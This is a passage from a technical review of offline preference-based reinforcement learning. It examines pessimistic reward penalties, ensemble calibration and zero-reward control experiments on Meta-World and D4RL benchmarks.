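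To see why, suppose half the recordings show a fast approach with a soft press, the other half show a slow approach with a hard press, and people rate the two as equally good. The difference in reward between the fast and slow approaches must then equal the difference between the hard and soft presses, but it could be positive or negative. Either fast and hard is the best combination and slow and soft the worst, or the reverse, and no number of further labels on these recordings would settle which. This is true even though every step of the best combination occurs in half of the data. Because either new combination could be worse than the reference, FREEHAND would stay with the recorded behaviour. Labels on 25-step segments fall between labels on steps and labels on whole trajectories, so experiments that use them probably have this problem to a lesser degree.

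When the transition probabilities are unknown, a version of FREEHAND also keeps a confidence set for them and takes the worst case over both rewards and transitions. This adds a second error term, for which coverage of single steps does suffice. Another extension handles comparisons between two actions in the same state, which people judge by how well things could go afterwards. The exponential dependence on the trajectory's total reward then disappears, because what matters is how much a single action can gain or lose. The algorithm for this case has no pessimistic step, but it needs an assumption about how often the best action is nearly tied with another action.

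Nobody can run the max-min step exactly on a neural network. Zhan and colleagues describe it as computationally hard in general and sketch a substitute that replaces the confidence set with a penalty on poor fit to the labels. The policy is trained to increase its gain over the reference, while the reward function is trained to reduce that gain without contradicting the labels too much. They report no experiment with this substitute. Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024) write in *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* that how to solve the optimisation in practice "remains unknown". Their method does not use a pessimistic reward and instead restricts the policy to actions near those behaviour cloning would take.

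### Neural ensembles and poor coverage

Practical methods therefore use an ensemble in place of the theorems' confidence set, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply. Pace and colleagues state that their penalised reward gives a lower bound on the true value only "under well-calibrated uncertainty estimates". Because the theoretical width of the confidence set can't be computed, they replace it with a multiplier chosen by the experimenter. Finding a good multiplier would normally require trials of the finished policy, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

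Calibration can fail because disagreement measures only the errors on which the members differ. Suppose that in the labelled pairs the gripper hovered near the button mainly in successful attempts. Since all the members learn from these labels, they may all come to reward hovering. The deviation is then close to zero, and no value of $k$ corrects the mistake. The confidence set in FREEHAND is safer in principle because it contains every reward function in the class that fits the labels, including one that rewards only pressing the button. An ensemble contains only the five or ten functions that the same training procedure happened to find.

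The best measurements of this come from language models. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and size, combining five random seeds for pretraining on general text with five for training on preferences. The models were nearly identical in accuracy on held-out comparisons. Medium-sized models for summaries, for example, scored 69.3% with a standard deviation of 0.7. But two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 candidate answers was best. Ensembles of models that shared their pretraining were less diverse and gave weaker protection. Even the more diverse ensembles failed when all members made the same mistake, and the trained policies then wrote summaries that were too long or too short, depending on the task, or overused a stock answer format. Robot reward models are usually small networks without such pretraining,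 so these numbers won't transfer, but the members of a robot ensemble also share labels and an architecture.

The theorems also assume that the true reward belongs to the chosen class and that people answer as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. A person who consistently judges a segment by its last second violates the second assumption, and enlarging the confidence set around the wrong model does not correct the resulting error.

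Even a perfectly calibrated LCB may not improve the result on a given dataset. If the uncertainty is the same everywhere, the penalty doesn't change the ranking. If the best behaviour is also the rarest in the comparisons, it receives the largest penalty. For example, if segment A is really worth 0.8, any $k$ above 0.8 makes the robot choose B and lose 0.2. And where the labels contain no information about how a better policy differs from the recorded behaviour, $C_r$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing for that policy. The only remaining guarantee is that the robot does at least as well as the recordings, which it could also achieve by copying them.

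## Experiments on whether a pessimistic reward helps

Testing a pessimistic reward requires adding only the penalty while holding the recordings, the comparisons, the reward model and the offline RL algorithm fixed. It also requires a wrong-reward control, which replaces the learned rewards with zero, random or negated ones, because a policy can score well by imitating good recordings. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports both tests, although neither was its main purpose.

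### A reward penalty switched on by itself

OPRIDE learns from very few comparisons, ten per task in most of the experiments. For each Meta-World task, Yang and colleagues recorded 1,000 trajectories. A scripted controller with added noise produced 50 of them, and a version that acted at random 80% of the time produced the other 950. A program compared pairs of 50-step segments, and IQL trained the policies.

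One of the baselines learns its reward with the Preference Transformer (PT), a network that processes a segment as a sequence. Another adds to PT the pessimistic reward estimate from provable data sharing (PDS), which Hu, Yang and colleagues introduced in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The two papers share lead authors, so poor implementation of the PDS baseline is unlikely to explain its results.

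Over 24 tasks, the average normalised score was 35.6 with the plain learned reward and 33.4 with the pessimistic one. The penalty raised the score on ten tasks, lowered it on eleven and left it unchanged on three. Some changes were very large. Plate-slide rose from 4.9 to 37.3 and bin-picking from 31.9 to 53.4, while push fell from 16.7 to 1.8 and push-wall from 74.8 to 3.4. Without push-wall, the average score would have risen by about 0.9 points, so these results show no general benefit or harm from the penalty.

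The penalty made less difference elsewhere. On six D4RL mazes, in which a simulated four-legged robot must reach a goal, it raised the average score from 50.4 to 51.7. On six D4RL locomotion datasets, it changed no score by more than 1.1 points. Yang and colleagues also collected human labels for five Atari games from 15 people, who each made 50 comparisons per game. The penalty lowered the score in four of the five games.

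The collapse on push-wall may have occurred because good behaviour was rare in the comparisons. Only 5% of the trajectories came from the less random controller. If ten random pairs contain 20 segments, the chance that none comes from those trajectories is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The members of an ensemble trained on one good segment or none are likely to disagree about good behaviour, and the penalty then falls on the recordings that the policy should copy. This is a guess, since the paper does not report where the penalties fell. The penalty strength, which is missing from the paper's list of settings, may also have been badly chosen.

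### Unlabelled transitions and the minimum reward

PDS was designed for a somewhat different problem, in which some recorded transitions have true rewards and the rest have none. It fits a reward model to the labelled transitions and gives the unlabelled ones a low estimate of their reward. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Yu, Kumar and colleagues had proposed the simpler rule of giving every unlabelled transition the lowest possible reward.

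Giving every unlabelled transition the minimum reward is the extreme case of subtracting a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation from its mean. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the ensemble's predictions for a transition have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Subtracting two standard deviations gives a reward of 0.5, while the minimum rule gives 0. If the true reward is 0.6, the first estimate is off by 0.1 and the second by 0.6. If the standard deviation is 0.5 instead, the lower bound is −0.3, which is clipped to 0, so the two rules agree. With a large enough multiplier, they agree on every unlabelled transition where the ensemble's predictions differ at all.

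Under the minimum rule, unlabelled transitions still contribute to the value function, because the target for a transition with zero reward includes the value of the next state. If an unlabelled movement brings the gripper to a place where labelled data show a high reward, the movement gets a high value too. In tasks that give a reward only on success, nearly all transitions do have the minimum reward. The rule does badly when the unlabelled recordings include the successes. A learned reward could identify them if its labels cover similar situations.

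In preference-based learning, no transition has a true reward label, so the minimum rule gives every transition a reward of zero. This is the same as a wrong-reward control.

### Zero rewards on the same recordings

Yang and colleagues ran this control and two others on seven of their tasks. One of the others gave each transition a random reward between 0 and 1, and the other multiplied the true reward by −1. The table shows the results alongside those for the learned rewards.

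| Task | PT | PT with PDS | OPRIDE | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee-push | 1.3 | 1.3 | 59.4 | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| Disassemble | 6.0 | 7.6 | 26.6 | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 |
| Hammer | 30.2 | 32.6 | 50.3 | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 |
| Push | 16.7 | 1.8 | 59.1 | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 |
| Push-wall | 74.8 | 3.4 | 102.2 | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 |
| Soccer | 51.3 | 41.5 | 45.4 | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 |
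| Sweep | 8.0 | 8.0 | 78.5 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 |
| Average | 26.9 | 13.7 | 60.2 | 36.7 | 36.2 | 17.8 |

The policy trained with all rewards set to zero scored higher than the policy trained on the pessimistic reward on six of the seven tasks, and higher than the policy trained on the plain learned reward on six. On average, the policy trained on the pessimistic reward scored slightly lower than the one trained on the negated true reward. If these columns are comparable, learning a reward from ten labels and adding a penalty worked worse than using no reward information.

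There is reason to doubt that the control runs are comparable with the others. According to the paper's main text, they used the same offline algorithm as OPRIDE, IQL. With zero rewards, IQL has no basis for preferring one recorded action to another and should reduce to behaviour cloning. But in the same paper, behaviour cloning scores 1.2 on push and 13.2 on hammer, while zero rewards score 57.5 and 38.1. According to the appendix, the control runs used the code that Li and colleagues released with their study of wrong rewards, so a difference in algorithm or settings may explain the gap. If so, some of the control's advantage over PT and PDS is not due to rewards.

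OPRIDE does better than all three wrong rewards on every task, but the margins vary a lot. It leads by about 50 points on coffee-push and sweep. On push it leads zero rewards by 1.6 points, and on soccer it leads negated rewards by 1.4. Both margins are smaller than the larger of the two reported spreads across runs. On hammer it leads random rewards by 4.2 points, only slightly more than the larger spread of 3.2. Yang and colleagues attribute OPRIDE's lead to the difficulty of their recordings. They say the noisy scripted controller produced all of the data in Li and colleagues' study but only 5% of their own.

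Varying the number of comparisons gives better evidence that the learned reward mattered. OPRIDE's score on hammer rose from 50.3 with ten comparisons to 75.9 with 20 and 79.9 with 100. On push it rose from 50.9 to 76.8 and then 84.0, though the table gives a higher score for ten comparisons. Staying near the data cannot explain these increases, because the recordings were the same throughout. The score on coffee-push barely rose after the first ten comparisons, and no such series exists for a penalised reward.

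### A lower discount factor in place of a lower reward

OPRIDE reduces the influence of uncertain estimates of future rewards on the present action, instead of penalising the reward itself. It trains two reward models and a value function for each, then compares the two values of each recorded action. For the 30% of actions in each training batch whose two values differ most, it lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7. A reward ten steps ahead normally keeps 90% of its weight, but it would keep less than 3% if all ten steps had the lower factor.

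The method is pessimistic only when values are positive, because the cautious target multiplies the next state's estimated value by 0.7 instead of 0.99. If that value is 6, the cautious target adds $0.7\times6=4.2$ to the immediate reward, while the normal one adds $0.99\times6=5.94$. If it is −6, the cautious target adds −4.2 instead of −5.94 and is therefore higher. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change comparisons between equally long segments, so labels alone don't determine the sign of the values. Yang and colleagues define rewards as lying between 0 and 1, which rules out negative values as long as the network's outputs stay in that range.

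The constant can also affect which actions count as uncertain. Suppose the two value functions differ by −3, 0 and 2 on three actions, so the first action has the largest variance. If one reward model has an extra constant that adds 10 to all its values, the differences become 7, 10 and 12, and the first action has the smallest variance. The rule also always selects 30% of a batch, so it lowers the discount on some actions even when the two models hardly differ anywhere.

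To isolate the effect of the discount, Yang and colleagues combined it with randomly chosen comparisons on seven tasks. On average, PT scored 45.8, the pessimistic reward 46.6 and the lowered discount 58.1. Adding OPRIDE's method of choosing comparisons raised the average to 83.5. This increase of about 25 points was roughly twice the gain from the lowered discount. OPRIDE selects the pairs of trajectories for which the two value functions differ most in their estimates of how much better one trajectory is than the other, and each model's constant cancels in this measure.

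The paper's direct test of "penalise reward" against "penalise discount factor" also changes how the preference comparisons are chosen. Its figures for the penalised reward are identical to those for PDS with random comparisons, while its figures for the lowered discount come from the full method with chosen comparisons. On inserting a peg, for example, the penalised reward scores 12.4 and the lowered discount 79.0. With random comparisons, the lowered discount scores only 13.8, so almost all of the difference comes from how the comparisons were chosen.

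Lowering the discount might also help by keeping the policy closer to the recordings. IQL multiplies each recorded action's estimated advantage over the average action by a constant, here 3, and weights the action by the exponential of the result. An advantage of 1 gives a weight of about 20, and an advantage of 0.3 gives about 2.5. A shorter horizon probably shrinks the advantages, so the policy copies the data more evenly. The low scores for behaviour cloning suggest that copying all actions equally wouldn't be enough on these tasks, but an experiment could settle whether uncertainty matters by lowering the discount on a randomly chosen 30% of actions. If that worked equally well, the gain would have nothing to do with uncertainty.

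Performance also depends on the settings. On four tasks, the average score was 84.7 with the discount lowered to 0.7, but 71.0 with 0.95 and 74.1 with 0.5. Selecting 10% or 50% of the actions instead of 30% also lowered the average by more than ten points. Yang and colleagues compared these values by scoring the finished policies in a simulator.

### Penalties inside a learned simulation

A penalty should matter more in a model-based method, which also needs rewards for simulated transitions. Pace and colleagues tested such a method, Sim-OPRL. They trained five transition models and five reward models, each on a random resample of its data, and lowered the reward where the models in either set disagreed. Sim-OPRL is pessimistic only when it trains policies. To choose a query, it simulates trajectories for several policies that might be the best and requests a comparison of the two trajectories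 about which the reward models disagree most.

The experiments measured how many comparisons each method needed to come within 20 points of the best possible score on a 100-point scale. A program answered the comparisons using the true reward. On D4RL data from a randomly moving half-cheetah, Sim-OPRL needed 50 comparisons, whereas choosing the most uncertain pairs from the recordings took 71 and choosing pairs at random took 108. In a simulation of patients with sepsis, Sim-OPRL needed 225 comparisons, and choosing the most uncertain recorded pairs took 642. A method allowed to act in the real environment needed 75.

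These gains aren't evidence for pessimism, because the experiment compares ways of choosing questions, and the baselines that chose pairs from the recordings used the same two penalties. The only test without penalties was in a toy problem with five states, four actions and episodes of three steps. The transition penalty had a weight of 0.5 and the reward penalty a weight of 0.1, and leaving both out when training the final policy lowered its return. Pace and colleagues attribute the drop to a state that the recordings don't show how to reach, which is a case of uncertainty about transitions. They never removed the reward penalty alone, so it is unknown whether it contributed anything.

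They also give an example in which pessimism leads to the wrong action. The first action is worth 0.8 on average and the second 0.4, but the data leave more doubt about what happens after the first. The first action's worst plausible value is 0.1 and the second's is 0.4, so a pessimistic learner takes the second even when it knows the true reward.

None of the runs used a wrong reward, but the half-cheetah data partly make up for that omission. With 30 comparisons and recordings of random movement, Sim-OPRL scored 49, and the method that chooses uncertain recorded pairs scored 47. Random movement scores about 0 on the usual scale, so a policy that only stayed close to the recordings could hardly have reached these scores. The learned reward must have contributed, with or without its penalty. This argument doesn't apply to the sepsis simulation, where the recorded treatment was optimal apart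 from 10% noise, so a policy could do well by copying it.

### Better worst cases and lower averages

*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) presents UA-PbRL, an algorithm that learns a probability distribution for each reward and then trains a policy to do well in its worst outcomes. The algorithm uses neither an ensemble nor a subtracted penalty.

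The method counts each comparison a trajectory wins as a vote for it and each one it loses as a vote against it. These counts determine a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown probability, over the trajectory's chance of beating an average one. Three votes for and one against give an estimate of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.19, while thirty for and ten against give the same estimate with a standard deviation of 0.07. Since trajectories rarely repeat exactly in continuous tasks, a neural network predicts the two counts, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, from the trajectory.

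The algorithm uses this distribution as a prior when it fits the rewards. For a trajectory compared only with average ones, with $w$ wins and $l$ losses, its update rule settles at

$$r=\log\frac{\alpha+w}{\beta+l}$$

where an average trajectory has $r=0$. Take $\alpha=\beta=1$. After a single win the reward is $\log 2$, about 0.69, and after ten wins it is $\log 11$, about 2.40. Maximum likelihood would make both rewards infinite. After a single loss the reward is −0.69 instead of minus infinity, so the prior raises the reward of a trajectory that has done badly in few comparisons. It pulls poorly tested trajectories towards the average, which is not the same as assuming they are bad.

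The method applies pessimism when training the policy. A transformer predicts a mean reward and a spread for each step, and a value function, trained with a penalty like CQL's, represents the distribution of possible returns. The policy maximises the CVaR of this distribution, which is the average of its worst outcomes.

Xu and colleagues tested a pessimistic reward in mazes and robot tasks with a risky region, where they added noise to the movements. Trajectories through this region varied more, so each kind appeared in fewer comparisons. A program supplied the preferences using both the true reward and the number of steps in the risky region. They report the average over 100 episodes, the average over the worst ten, and the number of risky steps.

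The experiments on the simulated Ant and Swimmer robots also included a version of UA-PbRL that maximises the average return instead of the CVaR. The true rewards are negative here, so a number closer to zero is better.

| Method | Ant: mean | Ant: worst tenth | Ant: risky steps | Swimmer: mean | Swimmer: worst tenth | Swimmer: risky steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learned reward | −1,815 | −3,092 | 58 | −2,822 | −4,513 | 333 |
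| UA-PbRL, average return | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53 | −2,575 | −4,070 | 231 |
| UA-PbRL, CVaR | −1,896 | −2,215 | 22 | −2,913 | −3,498 | 114 |

Pessimism improved the worst tenth of episodes and roughly halved the time spent in the risky region, but it lowered the mean reward of both robots. It would look harmful on a benchmark that reports only the mean. Ensembles showed a similar pattern in the mazes. When Xu and colleagues gave a risk-averse objective to a policy trained on five reward models, risky steps fell in all three mazes, for example from 266 to 172 in the first. Mean reward fell from 41 to 25 in the first maze, rose slightly in the second and fell slightly in the third.

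It is hard to tell whether the policies were avoiding noisy movements or uncertain rewards. Both widen the distribution of returns in the risky region, and CVaR penalises both. A policy that maximised CVaR would avoid the noise even if its reward were perfectly known. Replacing the learned vote counts with $\alpha=\beta=1$ raised the number of risky steps from 22 to 44 for Ant and from 114 to 252 for Swimmer, which suggests that the estimate of reward uncertainty contributes. However, this replacement also changed the mean rewards that the model learned, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the uncertainty.

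The tables for these tasks contain no run with zero or random rewards. Such a run would be informative because a risk-averse value function might avoid noisy movements even without preference data. Returns would all be equal with zero rewards and would vary with random ones, but the CQL-like penalty would favour recorded actions in either case.

In a small grid world, Xu and colleagues set the preferences so that a short route through the risky region won 60% of its comparisons with a long safe one. The learned rewards for the short route had a higher mean and a larger spread than those for the long one, and the risk-averse policy took the long route. The detour is sensible if the 40% of contrary answers reflect real danger, but if they are labelling mistakes, the robot has overruled the person's preference because of those mistakes.

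### An adversary in place of a confidence set

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, try to stay closer to the theory. They regard the confidence sets of the earlier proofs as intractable, along with the penalty in the theoretical version of Sim-OPRL (its implementation uses ensembles instead). Their algorithm, APPO, first fits an ordinary reward model $\hat r$ to the comparisons. It then sets up a game between the policy $\pi$ and a second reward function $r$, which tries to make the policy look bad compared with the recorded behaviour $\mu$:

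$$\min_r\;\Big(J(\pi;r)-J(\mu;r)+\lambda\,\mathcal E(r;\hat r)\Big)$$

The policy is trained to maximise its lead $J(\pi;r)-J(\mu;r)$ under the resulting reward. The last term limits how far the adversary can depart from the fitted model:

$$\mathcal E(r;\hat r)=\mathbb E_{\tau,\tau'\sim\mu}\Big|\big[r(\tau)-r(\tau')\big]-\big[\hat r(\tau)-\hat r(\tau')\big]\Big|$$

This is how much the two reward functions differ, on average, when comparing pairs of recorded trajectories. A constant added to every trajectory's reward cancels out, both here and in the comparison with the recorded behaviour.

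A small example shows what the adversary does. Let a fraction $p$ of the recordings press the button and the rest hover beside it, and let the fitted model put pressing ahead by 1. Consider a policy that always presses. If the adversary lowers the lead of pressing by one unit, the policy's advantage over the recordings falls by $1-p$. Two randomly drawn recordings differ in kind with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the adversary's penalty rises by $2\lambda p(1-p)$. Lowering the lead pays whenever

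$$p<\frac{1}{2\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=5$, the threshold is 10%. If 20% of the recordings show a press, the lead stays at 1 and the policy learns to press. If only 5% do, the adversary lowers the lead as far as its limits allow, and the policy keeps hovering. A neural network would blur this threshold, because it can't change its output for one kind of trajectory without affecting similar ones.

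The condition depends on how often pressing occurs in the recordings, not on how many comparisons include a press. Kang and Oh's guarantee assumes that the compared pairs come from the same distribution as the recordings, so frequent behaviour is also well labelled if there are enough labels. In practice, people may label only a few dozen pairs out of thousands of trajectories. The adversary would then not penalise behaviour common in the recordings, even if the fitted model had hardly any evidence about it.

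The version of APPO for unknown transition probabilities searches over value functions instead of rewards. It compares the values of the policy's action and the recorded action in recorded states, much as ATAC does in ordinary offline RL. Kang and Oh report performance comparable to the best existing algorithms on continuous control tasks. The argument for APPO therefore depends more on its having both a guarantee and an implementation than on higher scores.

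Such an algorithm could score well from the recordings alone. Suppose the fitted model gives every behavior zero reward. If 5% of the recordings show a button press, the adversary still makes pressing look bad, and the policy hovers. If 95% do, the adversary makes hovering look bad, and the policy presses the button without any information about what people prefer.

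## A first audit: constant and zero rewards on D4RL

Five years before Yang and colleagues ran their zero-reward control, Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) ran a similar one on the standard D4RL datasets in a workshop paper, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*. They wanted to test a way of learning rewards from comparisons, and first checked which datasets needed a reward at all. By their measure, 12 of the 17 did not. The 2023 journal version keeps the experiment, changes how it measures the loss, and adds results.

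The 2023 version calls the method OPRL, for offline preference-based reward learning. OPRL selects comparisons by the disagreement among seven reward models, measured as $p(1-p)$, and usually trains the policy on the learned reward with AWR. It does not lower the reward where the models disagree, so its results are not evidence about conservative estimates.

### Seventeen datasets without their rewards

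Shin and colleagues trained AWR on each dataset with the true rewards, with every reward set to zero, and with every reward set to the dataset's average. They averaged three runs of each. The table gives ten of the 17 results as raw returns, so numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | True | Zero | Average | "Random" | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 1152.1 | 963.6 | 1192.8 | 18.3 | 0.0% |
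| hopper-expert | 571.7 | 427.6 | 617.2 | 18.3 | 0.0% |
| halfcheetah-medium | 4096.0 | 3898.3 | 3984.4 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| halfcheetah-expert | 467.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 | −285.8 | 0.0% |
| halfcheetah-random | 11.0 | −48.3 | −49.4 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| maze2d-medium | 134.6 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| maze2d-umaze | 104.4 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
| flow-merge-random | 160.3 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
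| kitchen-mixed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 16.7% |
| kitchen-complete | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 25.0% |

On hopper-medium, a policy trained on a constant reward did slightly better than one trained on the true reward. On maze2d-medium, where a ball has to reach a fixed goal, the constant reward reduced the return by more than three quarters. The difference makes sense given how the data were collected. The hopper data come from a policy partly trained to hop forward, so copying it produces hopping. The maze data contain trips between randomly chosen points, and nothing in them distinguishes the goal from anywhere else.

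Shin and colleagues summarise each row as a degradation percentage. Let $T$ be the return with the true reward, and let $b$ and $w$ be the best and worst of the other three numbers. Then

$$\text{degradation}=100\%\times\frac{\max(T-b,\,0)}{T-w}$$

For maze2d-umaze, $b=56.5$ and $w=49.5$, so the degradation is $47.9/54.9$, about 87%. They kept datasets with degradation above 20% so that a learned reward would have enough room to improve on an uninformative one. Five datasets qualified: the two mazes, flow-merge-random (steering vehicles through a motorway merge), halfcheetah-random and kitchen-complete.

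The 2021 version divided by $|T|$ instead of $T-w$ and set the threshold at 25%. Dividing by $|T|$ works badly for raw returns because their zero point is arbitrary. On halfcheetah-random, dividing the gap of 59.3 points by a true-reward return of 11.0 gave a degradation of 539%. The new formula fixes this, but the same dataset is now right at the new threshold, with a degradation of 19.98% when calculated from the printed returns. If the threshold had stayed at 25%, halfcheetah-random would have dropped out and kitchen-complete would have been the borderline case.

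### Reading the "random" column

The values in the "random" column can't come from policies trained on random rewards, though a reader who knows the later literature might assume they do. Such training would have given a different value for each dataset and algorithm. Instead, all five half-cheetah datasets have −285.8 and all five hopper datasets have 18.3, although the recordings range from flailing to expert running. The values also stay the same when Shin and colleagues switch to another offline RL algorithm.

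The return of a policy that moves at random depends only on the robot. *Peng's Q($\lambda$) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives D4RL's reference value for a random half-cheetah as −280.18, which is close to −285.8. Shin and colleagues also set "performance of a random policy" to zero when they normalise their later results. So the audit has two wrong-reward controls, zero and average, and no run with random or negated rewards.

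Because the baselines include a random policy, the percentage doesn't measure the same thing on every dataset. On maze2d-medium the random policy scored 44.8, more than AWR scored with either uninformative reward, so the formula compares the policy trained on the true reward with an untrained one. On maze2d-umaze it compares it with a trained one. The worst baseline also varies, and is the random policy for the half-cheetah and the average-reward run for flow-merge. The percentages are good enough to sort datasets into two groups, but the ratio between two of them, such as 87% and 58%, doesn't measure how much more the reward matters on one dataset than on the other.

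The table lists 16.7% for kitchen-mixed, but the average reward scored 0.5 there and the true reward 0.3, so the formula gives 0%. Rounding the returns cannot explain the difference. A true-reward return of 0.30 and a best baseline of 0.25 would give exactly 16.7%, so the 0.5 may be a misprint. Both percentages are below 20%, so the error does not change which datasets were selected. Rounding could explain the kitchen-complete figure, since returns of 0.333 and 0.25 both print as 0.3 and give 25%. But in that case the dataset qualified on a difference of at most 0.1 between averages of three runs, and the table does not report the spread between runs.

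### Learners too weak to show an effect

A more serious problem concerns the rows with expert data, recorded from a fully trained policy. If an algorithm learns nothing from a dataset, it will fail with both the true reward and zero rewards, so the degradation will be near zero even if the reward matters a great deal on that dataset.

This seems to have happened to AWR. On the half-cheetah, where D4RL's reference expert earns 12,135, AWR trained on expert recordings earned 467.8 with the true reward and 493.1 with zeros, about 4% of the reference in both cases. On the hopper, it earned 571.7 with the true reward, against a reference of 3,234.3. On hopper-medium-expert, Shin and colleagues got 623 with AWR and the true reward, while Fu and colleagues had got 3,621.2 with plain behaviour cloning. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, Shin and colleagues got 669.9 with AWR and Fu and colleagues had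 got 6,267.3 with the same algorithm, so the low scores are probably due to the implementation or its settings.

They conclude that on expert data a trivial reward often leads to expert performance. Their AWR results can't support this, because AWR never came near expert performance on those datasets. Their results with bootstrapping error reduction (BEAR), an algorithm that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, do support it. On halfcheetah-expert, BEAR earned 11,329.1 with the true reward, 11,268.9 with the average reward and 10,627.6 with zero reward. This is convincing because BEAR is a strong learner that could have benefited from the true reward, yet it gained at most 7%.

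The medium rows agree more closely with earlier results. AWR scored 1,152.1 on hopper-medium, where Fu and colleagues reported 1,149.5 for the same algorithm, and its half-cheetah result is within 7% of theirs.

Shin and colleagues ran the audit with CQL and with batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) as well, another method that stays close to the recorded actions. Their tables for these algorithms and for BEAR still use the 2021 formula. Recomputing everything with the 2023 formula gives:

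| Dataset | AWR | BCQ | BEAR | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 87% | 81% | 32% | 75% |
| maze2d-medium | 86% | 74% | 0% | 71% |
| flow-merge-random | 58% | 94% | 0% | 37% |
| halfcheetah-random | 20% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| kitchen-complete | 25% | 0% | 12% | 14% |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 5% | 6% | 14% | 73% |
| hopper-medium | 0% | 9% | 0% | 0% |

Only maze2d-umaze exceeds 20% with all four algorithms. Kitchen-complete does so only with AWR. Halfcheetah-medium-replay looks useless for testing rewards with three of the algorithms but excellent with CQL, whose return fell from 5,602.9 to 1,145.4 with the average reward and to −512.2 with zeros. Whether a dataset "needs" a reward therefore depends on both the dataset and the algorithm, so somebody who trains with CQL can't rely on a list of datasets that need one if the list was made with AWR.

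Some of the zeros again come from failed training. With the true reward, BEAR scored 18.6 on maze2d-medium and 75.9 on flow-merge, both below the random policy. CQL's results on expert data are also erratic. On halfcheetah-expert, it earned 258.2 with the true reward and 3,546.6 with zero rewards, which is poor evidence that rewards do harm.

In the halfcheetah-random row, the effect of the reward depends heavily on the learner. On D4RL's normalised scale, AWR scored about 2.3 with the true reward and 1.9 with zeros, so the robot barely moved in either case. CQL scored about 28 with the true reward and 1 with zeros. The recordings therefore contained enough for the reward to make a large difference, but AWR could not make use of them.

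### Learned rewards on the datasets that passed

Shin and colleagues then tested OPRL with AWR, using a program that labelled pairs by their true return. They rescaled the results so that a random policy scores 0 and AWR with the true reward scores 100. Like D4RL's scale, this one has no reference point for a policy trained without reward information, but the audit's returns can supply one.

On maze2d-umaze, zero rewards correspond to a score of 10, and OPRL reached 93.5. On maze2d-medium, they correspond to −11, and OPRL reached 86.4. The high scores in both mazes clearly depend on the learned reward. On halfcheetah-random, zero rewards correspond to 80, so OPRL's 113.7 is an improvement, but most of that score does not come from the comparisons. Another variant, which measured uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a single network, scored 84.4, only slightly above the zero-reward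 score.

The paper also lists results for the datasets that failed the audit, which show why the audit was worth doing. On hopper-medium, five ways of choosing comparisons gave scores between 89.4 and 93.6, while the constant average reward corresponds to 103.6. Without that last figure, a reader would conclude that the learned rewards were nearly as good as the true one.

Choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement beat random choice on four of the five datasets that passed. On flow-merge, random choice scored 110.1 and disagreement scored 89.0, although the paper's discussion claims that disagreement did better on all five.

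### New tasks for the same recordings

Because so few D4RL datasets were suitable, Shin and colleagues built tasks whose desired behaviour differed from anything the recordings were made for. One task used recordings of a ball travelling between random points on a 5-by-3 grid in an open maze. From comparisons of short excerpts, OPRL learned to move the ball counter-clockwise around the maze. No recorded segment contained a complete orbit, so the policy had to join pieces of different trips. With other preferences, OPRL learned to make the ball orbit clockwise, stay near the top, or trace a "Z" or a digital "2". In a variant of the medium maze, 25 comparisons were enough for OPRL to learn to reach the goal by a detour around a forbidden region.

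Another task used a cart with a pole hinged on top. The recordings were 1,000 random trajectories of 200 steps each. Shin and colleagues trained three policies on them, one to balance the pole and two to spin it like a windmill, one in each direction. They counted the steps on which each behaviour occurred.

| Behaviour | Steps in the recordings | Steps with OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 23.1 | 111.4 |
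| Clockwise windmill | 71.4 | 128.2 |
| Counter-clockwise windmill | 72.1 | 190.4 |

This is better evidence for a learned reward than a high score on hopper-medium. Both directions of rotation were learned from the same recordings, and a tendency to stay near the data can't favour both over the recorded behaviour. Every trajectory also had the same length, so the learner couldn't gain anything from differences in length. The experiment didn't include a zero-reward run, but a policy that copied random movements would presumably stay near the middle column.

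In a pilot study, six people taught a goal location in the medium maze. Each labelled 100 random pairs, and OPRL trained on 15 of them. The average return across the six was 117.3 when the 15 were chosen by ensemble disagreement and 119.8 when they were chosen at random. With all 600 labels pooled to choose from, the returns were 122.6 and 122.5. Choosing by disagreement therefore had no measurable benefit, perhaps because 100 pairs leave little to choose from. The true reward gave 134.6 and zero rewards gave 34.5. The lowest return for any participant under either selection method was 93.7, so the human labels helped a great deal. All six participants also successfully taught the orbiting behaviour.

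### Cloning as an explanation

Why do zero rewards work at all? For AWR, Shin and colleagues have a short derivation. AWR trains its policy by maximising

$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\log\pi(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

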